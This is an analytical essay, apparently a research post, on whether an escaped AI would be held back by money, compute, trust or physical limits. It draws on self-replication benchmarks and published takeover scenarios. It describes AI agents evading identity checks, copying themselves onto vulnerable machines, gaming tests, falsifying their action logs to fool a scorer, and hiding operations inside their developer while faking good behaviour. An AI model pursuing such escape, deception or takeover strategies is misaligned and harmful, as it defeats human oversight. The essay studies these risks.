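Running a very large model across several servers falls somewhere in between. Hjalmar Wijk, who worked at ARC Evals (later METR), made a rough estimate for a 10,000-gigabyte model in *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum posts. He split the model across 20 servers with eight H100s each and assumed a fairly ordinary data-center connection. The chips would do useful work at only about 20–25% of their capacity. He thought this would probably work, but that the slow connection could become a serious obstacle for some other models. An AI might therefore be able to run many copies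 of itself but have nowhere to train a better successor.

### Buying a server and passing the check

Cloud companies can refuse customers who won't prove who they are, and governments can require them to ask for proof. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. A rule like that wouldn't cover a foreign company renting out its own machines, or a person buying chips in a shop.

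The least strict seller with enough hardware matters most to an AI. Wijk wrote that he could buy or rent chips from many places with hardly any identity checks. Somebody else in the same discussion had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before, without any check. Those 24 chips would be enough to run Kimi K2, but they are far fewer than the 1,000 that the AI with $50m would like.

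*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five leading models could do what an AI would need to do to replicate itself. Its 86 tasks covered getting resources, obtaining a model's parameters, installing a copy on new compute and keeping it running for a long time. The models could set up servers at cloud companies, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to make copies that lasted. A larger budget would have bought those models more servers without solving either problem.

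The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine on the hardest versions. But it had ten attempts at each task, and only one had to succeed. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds just 6.7% of the time has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A rate that low may be good enough for writing a program, since a failed attempt does little harm. It is much less useful for an identity check, because the seller may ban an applicant who fails twice.

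Later tests have focused more on copying than on buying. Liu and colleagues had agents keep an online service available on a computer cluster they could already use, while an automatic process kept shutting down parts of the service. Starting more copies in the same place didn't help for long, because the process shut those down too. The agents had to move the service to a new, separate installation.

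Most of the models started extra copies, but 14 of the 21 model versions never completed the move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, succeeding in 70% of its runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in only 20% and started too many copies in 80%. Nobody charged the agents for the hardware or asked who they were, so the failures came from poor judgment about how to use it, not from a lack of money or access.

Air and colleagues report that, in tests, models have also copied themselves without permission onto deliberately vulnerable machines. An AI that could do this reliably outside a test wouldn't have to pay or pass an identity check, at least until the owners noticed. But neither of these later tests involved renting a server from a wary company, so they don't show whether newer models could do what was hard for the 2025 models.

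### Could people shut an AI out?

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that self-replicating AIs deserved much more attention, because an AI that could pay for its own chips could multiply. Segerie expected the number of copies to level off eventually, but thought the AI might by then be as hard to eradicate as an endemic virus.

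The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that this was not a very compelling threat. He argued that an AI like this would live on the fringes of society, constantly avoiding people who wanted to shut it down. It might make money from crime, which Ngo agreed was hard to stop, but he thought it would be relatively easy to stop the AI from paying for compute.

Online crime by an AI would probably be hard to prevent. Fraud has continued for decades despite the efforts of banks and police, and a government that wants to prevent it has to protect millions of possible victims. Far fewer companies sell hardware, especially large clusters, and they can ask customers what they plan to do with it.

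Wijk doubts that cutting off the supply completely would be so easy. He says an AI with enough money would still have to get the chips, set them up, maintain them, and avoid being shut down, but he thinks an AI about as capable as humans could do all of this in a world much like today's.

Ngo's argument is weakest for small purchases. Many chips are already in private hands, including gaming chips sold in ordinary shops, and nobody tracks most of them. Wijk expects that some countries would have looser controls even if the US and its allies imposed strict ones. But he doesn't expect the AI to get 5% or more of the world's chips, and he thinks its share could shrink as better chips come out and companies handle them more carefully.

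They disagree less than it seems, because an AI can do a lot with a small share of the world's chips. Suppose there were 10 million suitable chips (an invented figure). Five percent would be 500,000, but the AI with $50m is trying to buy only 1,000, or 0.01%. Even if authorities kept it from buying 99.9% of the supply, it would run out of money before it ran out of chips to buy.

Setting up the chips takes physical work, so an AI without a body would have to pay people to do it or find a company willing to host the machines. Wijk thinks it could find hosts in many parts of the world. That seems plausible for a few servers, which don't need much electricity. But a large cluster needs a lot of power, as well as cooling and repairs, all of which make it easier to notice.

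Avoiding shutdown is the most uncertain part. Ngo argues that an AI becomes easier to detect as it puts more copies to work. Wijk replies that it could split into dozens or hundreds of separate groups, and that governments have found it very hard to eliminate insurgencies and hacker networks. If there were 50 groups, each with a 30% chance of being caught in a year, the AI would lose about 15 of them on average, but there would be almost no chance of losing all 50 if the risks were independent. But if the groups all run copies of one model with the same blind spot, investigators who catch one may be able to catch the rest.

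Insurgents also have advantages that an AI might not, such as sympathetic neighbors and somewhere to live. An AI's groups have to keep paying for electricity and hardware, and investigators can look for those payments.

Partial enforcement could make money more important to the AI. Suppose the authorities reduce the number of processors it can get from 5,000 to 2,000, and the remaining sellers charge $40,000 instead of $20,000. The AI with $50m could then run only 71 units, although there would be enough processors for 200. Money would be its main limit until it had $140m, and after that the limit would be processors.

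An AI of this size would not necessarily be dangerous. Ngo points out that it would have to improve itself as fast as the leading AI companies improve their models, but with far less compute. Wijk agrees that it would be surprising if the AI could compete with those companies in normal conditions, and adds that it would need further abilities, or many more resources, before it could take over.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worried that people might want to slow down AI development because of the risks, and that AIs outside anyone's control would carry on regardless. He guessed that such AIs, if powerful, might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. Ngo answered that a world able to agree on such a slowdown could also restrict these AIs severely.

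This reply only partly answers Greenblatt's worry. A slowdown mostly has to restrain a few large companies that have offices and employees, whereas shutting out an AI completely requires watching a much larger number of small sellers. A slowdown could also help the AI if it left companies with spare chips they wanted to rent out. But the AI would still need a lot of chips in one place to make rapid progress, and those are the easiest to control.

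### An AI that is short of compute

Access to hardware is most likely to limit an AI that is good at making money, has a plan that needs a lot of processors, and can't persuade large sellers to accept it as a customer. Training a successor is the clearest case. Suppose the training needs 20,000 processors in one place for three months. At $20,000 a year each, they would cost $100m, which an AI with $300m could afford. But few companies own clusters that large, and they would probably want to know who the customer was.

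Such an AI might try to buy a company that already has a long contract for compute. It would also have a strong reason to become more efficient. The AI with $50m and access to only 500 processors runs 50 units. Halving the number of processors each unit needs would double that to 100. The same improvement would give an AI with the same budget and plenty of processors available only a quarter more units, from 100 to 125.

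An AI short of compute might also switch to a smaller model that runs on chips anyone can buy. But a smaller model may make more mistakes and earn less, so the AI could end up short of money as well.

### Why money matters less inside the developer

An AI that is still inside its developer's systems doesn't have to find a seller. People buy its chips, pay for its electricity and repair its machines because they want the work it does. Suppose a developer gives its AI the use of 100,000 processors. At $20,000 each per year, they would cost $2bn annually. If the AI secretly had $50m and could spend it all on processors, it would gain the use of 2,500 more for a year, an increase of 2.5%.

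Losing the developer's confidence would cost the AI far more. If worried staff cut its share of the hardware by 10%, it would lose 10,000 processors, which would cost $200m a year to replace. So the AI would gain more by convincing people it was useful and safe than by making money for itself.

When an AI cannot buy hardware, its behavior is hard to interpret. A misaligned AI that wanted to keep the hardware it had would do good work, follow the rules when it thought somebody might be checking, and avoid asking for unusual permissions. An AI that shared its developer's goals would behave in much the same way. The misaligned AI would also have no bank balance or rented hardware, so it would leave few of the signs that might reveal what limits an escaped AI.

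An AI might be dangerous inside a company even if it couldn't survive outside. Wijk suggested that an AI wouldn't pose a threat if it clearly lacked the skill to avoid being shut down. Greenblatt replied that AI companies might give their AIs a great deal of freedom internally, with few controls by default, though he didn't think the risk was very large. Wijk accepted the point and said his argument applied only to AIs operating independently.

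In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Money could still matter to an AI inside its developer, for example if it wanted to hire people outside the company without its developer knowing. It would also benefit if the company made more money, since the company could then buy more chips. An AI with no money of its own might therefore get a larger cluster by helping to sell its developer's products.

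It could also try to use some of the existing hardware for its own purposes. Taking 1% of the 100,000 processors would give it 1,000, as many as the AI with $50m can afford to rent. But it would risk losing access to all the others, because the people who paid for them could turn them off.

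## Why the lack of a decisive technological edge makes budgets matter

An AI with good enough technology wouldn't have to worry about people turning off its processors. It could make better ones, or prevent anyone from reaching the switch. The AI with $50m has no such lead, so, like everybody else, it has to buy processors and hire people.

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage broadly enough that allies, factories or a very large bank balance could count, as well as technology. Money can therefore be part of a decisive advantage or a substitute for one. But he focuses mostly on what the AI can do.

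### Bostrom's six superpowers

*Superintelligence 8*, a later post in the reading group on Bostrom's book, lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. The right-hand column, which isn't Bostrom's, adds how each might affect the AI's budget.

| Superpower | What the AI could use it for | Effect on its need for money |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself smarter | It needs fewer outside researchers |
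| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | It wastes less on plans that fail |
| Social manipulation | Escaping control and winning support | More people help it for nothing |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping control | It buys less compute |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | It buys less of other people's equipment |
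| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on taking over | It can afford more |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of the world. An AI could be better at hacking than any living person and still not qualify, because the world's security teams might together match it. An AI that earned $1bn a year would also fall far short, because the world economy produces around $100 trillion a year.

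The standard for having a superpower also rises as other people get better tools. An AI could lose a superpower without getting any worse, because everyone else had started using a newer model.

### Turning one ability into another

An AI might not need to start with all six. The post suggests that an AI very good at AI research could use that ability to give itself social skills.

One commenter argued that money could replace a superpower. An AI that couldn't improve its own intelligence could use superhuman social manipulation to get human AI researchers to do it, but an AI with ordinary human social skills and a lot of money could probably get their help too. It could raise the money by hacking or running businesses. The commenter thought none of this would need more than basic human-level strategy.

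An AI could plausibly buy an ability by hiring researchers, but this probably wouldn't give it a superpower in Bostrom's sense. AI companies also hire researchers and can give them far more hardware. The AI's team would still have to outperform everyone else's.

Other readers discussed how rich an AI could get by trading shares. One thought it might make billions of dollars, but would then have to buy companies and run them. Another expected people to close the world's stock markets, or require trading in person on paper, before they let a single trader become dominant. If so, the AI might be short of money while it was small, but its access cap would tighten as it got richer because fewer people would be willing to trade with it.

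### What a technological edge saves

An invention that made each unit about a quarter cheaper would help the AI with $50m roughly as much as having its own robots would. That would be useful but not decisive.

A much more expensive plan requires a much larger technological edge. If a plan would cost anyone else $50bn, the AI has to get a thousand times as much out of each dollar as they would. At roughly that level, it would need cheap inventions that could do the work of whole industries. With an even larger edge, it might not need money at all, since prices are mainly useful when many different people trade with one another. A single AI that ran the entire economy could allocate resources without prices.

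Some technological leads can still take a lot of money to use. *The free world must prevail*, an essay about military competition between countries, argues that a leader in AI could also win through mass production, with robot factories making millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Even at a hypothetical $1,000 each, a billion drones would cost $1 trillion.

Factories that could build more factories would change this. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a company with a monopoly on the best AI. Even spending $1 trillion a year, the company couldn't buy most of the world's physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion. But if it had $1 trillion of capital that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months.

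An AI that started with $50m of such capital would need 23 doublings to pass $400 trillion, while the company would need nine. Starting with 20,000 times less money would delay the AI by only 14 months if capital doubled every month, but by 14 years if it doubled every year. Forethought originally estimated a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AI can do all the intellectual work that people can, but later thought that rapid progress in software might make faster doubling more plausible. The starting budget therefore matters a lot unless the AI already has extraordinary technology.

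### Inventing things costs money too

An AI clever enough to invent technology that gave it a decisive edge would still need a budget for laboratories, materials and repeated trials. Game-playing programs became superhuman partly because they could play against themselves any number of times at almost no cost, and each game had a definite result. A failed laboratory experiment uses up materials and time, and the reason for the failure may not be clear.

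Suppose each trial of a new device costs $2m and has a 5% chance of working (these figures are invented). With $50m, the AI can afford 25 trials and has a 72% chance of at least one success. With $100m, its chance is 92%. If better ideas raised the chance per trial to 20%, $50m would almost certainly be enough, and on average the AI would succeed after spending $10m. So intelligence saves money here, but the AI still has to pay for at least one trial and wait for the results, which may take years.

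Some inventions would even raise an AI's costs. The most advanced chip factories use machines that are extremely difficult to build. An AI would need less specialized knowledge to use electron beams, which can draw finer patterns with simpler equipment. But electron beams are so slow that it might have to fill square kilometers of warehouses with this equipment, which would cost a lot more.

The objection is a good one until the invention works. An AI could be very short of money while developing a decisive technology and have little use for money afterwards.

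### When everyone has equally good AI

Now suppose the AI's rivals run models as good as it is. None of these AIs has a superpower in Bostrom's sense, even if each is better than any person at all six abilities. They differ mainly in how many copies they can run and what equipment those copies can use, and both cost money.

There is a more general argument that AI will make money more powerful. Today, rich people often struggle to turn money into results because they need talented employees. Talent is rare and hard to recognize in a field you don't know, and the best people often care about something besides pay. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX has achieved far more.

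AI could remove these difficulties. Once a model is known to work well, anyone can run as many copies as they can afford chips for, and the copies will work on whatever the owner chooses. An investor could start hundreds of AI-run companies without finding any founders. Money would then buy more than it does now, and people without it would find it harder to succeed through talent.

This argument depends on AI being able to do nearly all paid work, which the models of late 2026 couldn't do. It is also about capital in general, including factories and data centers. Their owners may prefer to keep them, in which case having cash isn't as good as having the data center.

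On this argument, an escaped AI's $50m would buy more, but so would everybody else's money. A talented newcomer can sometimes beat a richer competitor, as SpaceX did, because the competitor can't hire the same talent. An escaped AI would have that advantage only until its rivals got a model as good. After that, it would be competing with equally capable rivals that had more money.

### How far the AI would be outspent

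The most serious objection to the idea that an AI could gain power through money is that many people have more of it. If the AI's technology is no better than anyone else's, it will lose to them.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend $720–740bn on capital projects in 2026 (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). The total for five companies is up to $828bn (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Governments spend on a similar scale. Forethought's $1 trillion a year is more than the US government spends on physical capital.

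Nobody knows how much an escaped AI could raise, so the budgets here are assumptions. The smallest is about what Truth Terminal's meme coins were worth on paper, and the largest is what an AI might make if it traded very successfully.

| The AI's budget | Share of the four companies' $720bn | How much more it must get from each dollar to match them |
|---|---|---|
| $1m | 0.00014% | 720,000 times |
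| $50m | 0.007% | 14,400 times |
| $10bn | 1.4% | 72 times |

Fitzgerald reports that the four companies spent over $210bn in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $95m an hour, so they spent the equivalent of the AI's $50m roughly every half hour.

The comparison exaggerates the opposition, because the companies are spending this money to compete with one another and serve customers, not to stop an escaped AI. An AI that only wants to keep a thousand copies running needs enough money to pay for them, and Amazon's wealth affects it only if Amazon's purchases push up the price of chips.

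Relative budgets matter when the AI has to beat somebody. Economists often model a contest, such as two groups lobbying for opposite laws, with a simple formula:

chance of winning = own spending ÷ (own spending + rival's spending)

If the AI and its rival each spend $50m, the AI has a 50% chance of winning, and another $1m adds about half a percentage point. If the rival instead spends $950m while the AI still spends $50m, the AI's chance is 5%, and another $1m adds only about a tenth of a point. The rival could cancel that gain by raising its spending by 2%. Money is still the AI's binding constraint, in the sense that more would help, but each extra dollar helps very little. An AI in this position would do better to avoid the contest and look for a plan that nobody was spending money to oppose.

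### Could it catch up by growing?

The AI could try to save and reinvest until it was no longer outspent. If it grows at the same percentage rate as its rivals, it never catches up. It may even fall further behind, because Forethought argues that advanced AI could make larger economies grow faster than smaller ones. It uses this equation for an economy's output at time t:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

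Y₀ is initial output, and k is a constant shared by all economies. Suppose one economy is twice the size of another and starts out growing at 10% a year, while the smaller one starts at 5%. The larger economy will be three times the size of the smaller after five years and 11 times after nine.

That applies to economies that don't trade. When two economies trade, they grow more like a single large economy, and the smaller one can also copy inventions instead of making its own. An escaped AI would therefore have a strong reason to keep trading with everyone else, and people who wanted to contain it would have an equally strong reason to stop that trade.

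*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, simulated 4,000 contests between two economies to test how an early lead in AI might become permanent. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In 96% of those cases, the leader had a self-reinforcing technological lead, in which better AI helped it develop still better AI. Only about 4% of those leaders got there mainly by reinvesting their income in hardware.

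Those percentages partly reflect the assumptions, since technology was self-reinforcing in more than half of the range Sytsma sampled. But that doesn't explain all the difference. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 simulations without self-reinforcing technology produced a hundredfold gap, compared with more than three-quarters of the others.

Sytsma also let the follower fight back once the leader was five times richer, by restricting the leader's hardware and slowing its research. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12% of the cases with it. The model covers two economies with obedient AI, so it is only a rough guide to an escaped AI, which would also start far behind. Still, it suggests that an AI relying on money alone would seldom become dominant and would be fairly easy to hold back.

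Copying a better model wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma points out that catching up in ability doesn't close the gap in infrastructure. An escaped AI could be as capable as its rivals and still have only 1,000 processors while they have millions.

A more optimistic argument is that people can use any strategy an AI can. If people control 99% of the world's resources and a misaligned AI controls 1%, the people could divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI, and all copy its strategy. On average, they should together end up with 99% of whatever there is to gain. But this works only if the AIs that people use are as good at pursuing people's goals as the misaligned AI is at pursuing its own. If those AIs are also misaligned, much of the 99% may not serve people's goals.

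### A small advantage in the right place

An attacker doesn't have to outspend its opponents everywhere. Suppose a government spends $10bn protecting 1,000 equally important targets, or $10m on each. An AI with $50m has 1/200th as much money in total, but it could spend five times as much attacking one target as the government spends defending it.

This is a serious reply to the point about budgets, but defenders have advantages too. A software fix can protect every target that uses the software. Defenders can also send help after the first attack, and an AI that fails may reveal itself and lose everything. Even if the AI takes a target, keeping it is much harder.

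But an AI could do terrible harm without keeping anything it gained. Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, therefore introduces the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to threaten human society with catastrophe, even if the AI couldn't dominate the world. Catastrophe here means serious damage to human well-being around the world and at least ten million deaths. An AI that destroyed civilization and itself at the same time would have had a major strategic advantage, though never a decisive one in Bostrom's sense.

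Sotala argues in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that an AI could reach this level by being strong in only a few "crucial capabilities", such as social manipulation or cyberwarfare. How strong it would have to be depends on the world's defenses. Superhuman intelligence isn't always necessary, since anyone authorized to use a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. Such a person's advantage comes from their position, not their personal wealth.

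Rivalry could make an AI act before it has much money. Suppose it has a 5% chance of success if it acts now. Waiting two years to save more would raise that to 20%, but there is an 80% chance that another AI will act first and ruin its plan. Waiting therefore gives it only a 4% chance overall, so it acts now. Sotala describes a scenario like this, in which several fairly weak AIs attack despite knowing that they will probably fail, and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

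If opponents can outspend an AI, that is therefore a much better reason to doubt that it could take and keep power than to doubt that it could be dangerous. Budgets matter most when an AI wants something lasting, because the AI has to keep paying to hold what it has gained while others try to take it away.

### When the large budget is on the AI's side

The comparison with big companies also assumes that they would use their money against the AI. Sotala suggests that a company might instead put an AI in charge because it made better decisions than people did, or because competitors were doing the same. The AI might officially only give advice, but if the advice had never been wrong, employees might not want to risk their jobs by ignoring it.

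In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows a strategy AI's advice until the company is too powerful for anyone to stop. Fitzgerald puts Google's planned capital spending for 2026 at $195–205bn. An AI that could direct even 1% of that would have about $2bn, 40 times as much as the AI with $50m, and sellers would be happy to deal with it because their customer would be Google.

AI could gain control without a sudden leap in technology. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala describes companies gradually handing work to machines because the machines are cheaper, faster or more accurate, until AI runs large parts of society. An AI that gained control this way would need people's approval more than money of its own, as would an AI inside its developer's systems.

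## Published takeover scenarios, sorted by what limits the AI

Detailed scenarios of AI takeover differ a lot in what the AI runs short of. *On economics of ASI agents* argues that safety research pays too little attention to who would pay for a dangerous agent's compute. One way to compare the scenarios is to ask, at each stage, whether doubling the AI's money would change the outcome.

### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies

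In 2022, Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes imagined that an AI as able as a skilled remote worker would arrive around 2036. It would have strong software skill and ordinary human persuasion, but no body and no technological lead. Its advantage would be numbers. Karnofsky assumed that training it would take about 10³⁰ computing operations, and that running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ a second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years

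The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year with the computing power it had used for training. That number equals about 6% of the world's working-age population.

The AI's main limit at this stage is what the developer lets the copies do. Doubling the AI's own money would change nothing, because the developer supplies the hardware. A critic of the essay calculated that 10³⁰ operations would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, with the price halving every two and a half to four years. Even at the faster rate, the computing would cost more than $150bn in 2036.

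Money matters more if the copies can keep what they earn. At the 2021 price, a copy would cost about $32,000 a year to run. If it earned $64,000, it could pay for another copy each year, and the population would double annually. Karnofsky expected AIs to reinvest their earnings until there were billions of them. But three billion copies would need ten times as much computing every year as it took to train the AI, and chip factories can't make enough chips for that at short notice. Hardware would then replace money as the main limit, unless the AIs found ways to run more copies on the same chips, which Karnofsky also expected.

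The copies would still be vulnerable, because people could shut down the few places that held most of the servers. Karnofsky thought the AIs would need an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could safely run servers, do research and eventually build robots and weapons. Human allies could rent it for them, so that it officially belonged to people. He thought a fairly modest amount of property would be enough, so the main limit is trust rather than rent, because the AIs would need people willing to sign the lease and keep quiet. They wouldn't need these people if they could use a company's servers as their headquarters while appearing to work for the company.

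After that, the headquarters could grow by earning money and buying more property and hardware. To overpower the world's armies, the AIs would also have to manufacture a great deal of equipment. Physical action would therefore be the last limit, unless people had already put AIs in charge of large numbers of robots and drones.

The critic expected delays much earlier than this. An invention earns little until somebody has developed, tested and sold it as an approved product, which takes around 10 to 15 years for a drug. The developer might have only six months to two years before its competitors had similar AI. It could borrow against its inventions in the meantime, so it would be short of time rather than money. It would also struggle to find useful work for a million new workers at once, let alone 300 million.

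The critic also thought that governments would be heavily involved and might build guarded research sites with their own power supplies. An AI working at one of these sites would already have a headquarters, so it would not need to persuade anyone to lease it one.

Karnofsky considered a second world, in which people deliberately give AI very little hardware. He thought this might be even more dangerous, and borrowed Shulman's description of it as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". An AI that hacked enough servers to make a few copies of itself and recruited a few allies would find plenty of idle machines to rent and little competition for them. Money would be its main limit for most of its growth. Even so, starting with twice as much money would remove only one of the 20 doublings between a single copy and a million.

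The real world in late 2026 is closer to Karnofsky's first version. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers, so an escaped AI would have to outbid them.

Several abilities he assumed have arrived early. Claude Fable 5.2 can already do a large share of freelance projects as well as a professional, ten years before 2036. In Air and colleagues' tests, models broke into vulnerable machines and copied themselves onto them. Agents have also organized themselves into large teams without permission. But AI is still worse than a skilled remote worker at some tasks, and nobody has found an AI headquarters.

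### Shulman's cyberattack

In 2023, Shulman told Patel that people might lose control of an AI early on without knowing it. The programs that train, monitor and restrict an AI run on computers, and an AI that could break into those computers could change the programs. People would then receive reassuring reports and go on buying chips and building robots, which the AI would later control.

Shulman's AI has extraordinary software skill and is at least as persuasive as a successful politician, but it has no body at first. Doubling its money wouldn't help it break in, and it wouldn't help afterwards because people would be paying for everything. Its progress would depend on how quickly people built the robots and whether they kept trusting it.

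He thought the AI would find it very hard to keep that trust until it had taken over the servers. It would have to do good work whenever people could check it, including producing good plans for suppressing an AI rebellion. This is partly why he put the chance of a forcible takeover at only one in four or one in five.

Some AIs might be unable to wait for people to build robots, for example because they expected newer models to replace them. They would need other ways to act in the physical world. Shulman suggested they could steal money, as North Korea does, and use it to hire people. More money would help, but he didn't think even tens of billions of stolen dollars would pay for armed forces on the scale of a country's. An AI with $40bn would have much the same problem as one with $20bn, so its main limit would be its ability to act in the physical world.

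The AI could also offer its technology to a country that had fallen behind, in exchange for server farms and workers. Shulman thought such technology might be worth as much as the planet, so a lack of money would hardly limit the AI. It would be limited by whether the country's leaders believed its promises. Patel hoped that no government would be foolish enough to accept, but Shulman replied that each might fear that another would accept. He also thought that an AI might threaten governments with mass destruction, which would work only if they believed it could carry out the threat.

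A large AI that escaped early would be in a weaker position than one that stayed on its developer's servers, because it would need money and access to hardware from the first day. Shulman and Patel discussed an 80-terabyte model. A single copy would need 1,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At an invented price of $20,000 per chip per year, each copy would cost $20m a year, so an AI with $50m could run only two for a year. It could make a smaller version of itself, but that version would lose some of its abilities.

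By October 2026, parts of Shulman's account had happened. Sourbut (2026) says in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents had broken out of their test environments and into other people's systems. Full escape and secret infiltration of a developer were still hypothetical.

### The Rogue Replication Timeline

Karnofsky and Shulman mostly describe a few developers with very powerful AI, while *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* describes many weaker AIs with different owners and goals. Alvin Ånestrand wrote it as an alternative to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a fictional company called OpenBrain builds increasingly powerful agents.

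In the Timeline, somebody releases a capable open model in mid-2026, and people set copies of it loose, often with some cryptocurrency to get started. By November 2026, about 100,000 copies are running without oversight. Of these, 70% focus on earning money, 20% do cyberwarfare for governments, 7% have various other goals and 3% aim to cause destruction.

Money largely explains these shares. The copies that earn money often start with some, and they spend most of their profits on compute, so they spread fastest. The cyberwarfare agents have government funding. An AI with a cause but no income would struggle to keep up.

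At this stage, the AIs hack about as well as human professionals and can persuade some people to help. They have no bodies and are less capable than the best models inside AI companies. They are similar to the kind of AI most likely to be short of money.

The number of copies grows tenfold in five months, to about a million by April 2027, so it doubles about every 45 days. If every copy had had twice as much money in November, the population might have reached a million about six weeks sooner.

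By then most of the copies run Agent-2, a large model that leaked after China stole it from OpenBrain. Ånestrand expected the model's size to limit the population to a few million copies at most, only one or two doublings away. After that, hardware would be the main limit, because twice as much money would mostly push up the price of the same chips.

In the story, many governments make it a crime to pay or help these AIs, and require cloud companies to check their customers' identities thoroughly. Many of the AIs get around the checks by hacking, or with help from people they have paid, persuaded, deceived or threatened. The cloud companies oppose the rules because they make a lot of money from these customers.

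One cloud company notices several accounts making large purchases with cryptocurrency and realizes that the customer is probably an AI. If the company told the authorities, they would probably confiscate the AI and pay the company nothing. Instead, somebody at the company copies the AI and sells access to it.

In reality, nobody had found anything like 100,000 escaped AIs by November 2026, but there were smaller incidents. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, reported that a malicious agent was searching for exposed language models to hijack for a cryptomining operation. The agent resembles the Timeline's money-earners, except that it doesn't pay for the models it hijacks. Its growth may therefore depend more on how many exposed models it can find than on how much it earns.

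Later in the Timeline, a much stronger AI called Agent-4 escapes from OpenBrain. To work out what might happen then, Ånestrand compared four other stories about AIs that get loose:

- **Clippy** uses a cryptocurrency scheme to pay for compute and easily passes the identity checks. It then takes over a billion devices through a software flaw. Money limits it only until then, and it soon has technology that nobody can match.
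- **U3** escapes unnoticed while another copy keeps improving inside the company, with the company's hardware. It tricks scientists into doing its experiments, and wins over criminal groups and cults that help it build industry. It depends far more on other people's trust and labor than on its own money.
- **ALICE** escapes, but its developer announces this almost immediately. It contacts the US president with demands, and may want compute, wealth and materials for robots, so it isn't clear which it needs most.
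- **Several weaker AIs** leak onto the internet in the fourth story. Shortages of data and compute hold back AI in general, so they probably couldn't improve quickly even if they were rich.

Ånestrand points out that the stories about U3 and Clippy both assume advanced robots. Without those robots, both AIs would need people for much longer, and money might matter again.

Ånestrand was inclined to have Agent-4 itself hide, because an open attack might lead governments to switch off chips worldwide. Agent-4 would develop its successor outside OpenBrain's data centers. If that took a large cluster, it would be short of compute even if it was very rich.

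### Cotra's takeover from inside the company

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, it began on 7 or 8 July, when agents stuck on their test tasks found one another through a shared software package. More than 50 joined within three hours, and within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task. Over the next two days, some agents began to coordinate the others and assign hundreds of them to different projects. On 11 and 12 July, hundreds joined the attack.

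About 1,200 agents took part in the messaging and 700 in the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents succeeded through software skill and cooperation and didn't need to buy anything.

Import AI (2026) quotes Cotra's impression that the attack was "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, with the AIs first taking over the AI company. She thought that within six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside a company. She didn't predict a takeover by then. Her sequence runs roughly as follows:

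1. Agents set up a hidden operation on the company's computers.
2. They interfere with the systems that are supposed to detect it.
3. The company goes on buying hardware and developing stronger models, and the agents bring these models into the operation.
4. The company gives the models more and more of its work, until they control it.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the models, which can then seize power by force.

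Doubling the agents' own money would make little difference at any of these steps. The agents need strong software skills and must keep the company's trust, but they don't need bodies or better technology than everyone else. If the company discovered the operation and shut it down, any agents that escaped would have to find their own hardware, and money could quickly become their main limit.

Cotra's 50% is a subjective impression. The agents were mostly trying to pass their tests, and trying to gain lasting control of a company would be a big step beyond that. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Vishal Misra, a computing professor, who says the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and blames very lax security.

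But the investigators also found agents trying to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the records, agents had disguised commands as other commands. They did this to fool an automatic scorer, but people might rely on the same records, so this is uncomfortably close to Cotra's second step. If Misra is right about the security, the company could do a lot to prevent the later steps by improving it, but restricting the agents' bank accounts would do almost nothing.

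Ortutay reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. AIs that did this could use other people's machines without renting them, so they would need much less money for compute.

### Five capability profiles

The AIs in these scenarios fit roughly into five profiles. "Units" are the teams of 10 processors and 5 people from the earlier model.

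| Main limit | Software skill | Persuasion | Physical action | Technological edge | What an extra $1m buys | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Strong enough to make a profit | Strong enough to find customers and staff | Weak, so it hires people | None | About two more units | It soon spends new money, at ordinary prices |
| Compute | Strong | Can't win over large hardware sellers | Can't make its own chips | None | Little, except dearer chips from resellers | It offers far more than the list price and tries to use fewer chips |
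| Trust | Strong | Too weak for the help it needs | Weak | None | Higher pay offers that people still refuse | Sensitive jobs stay empty while its balance grows |
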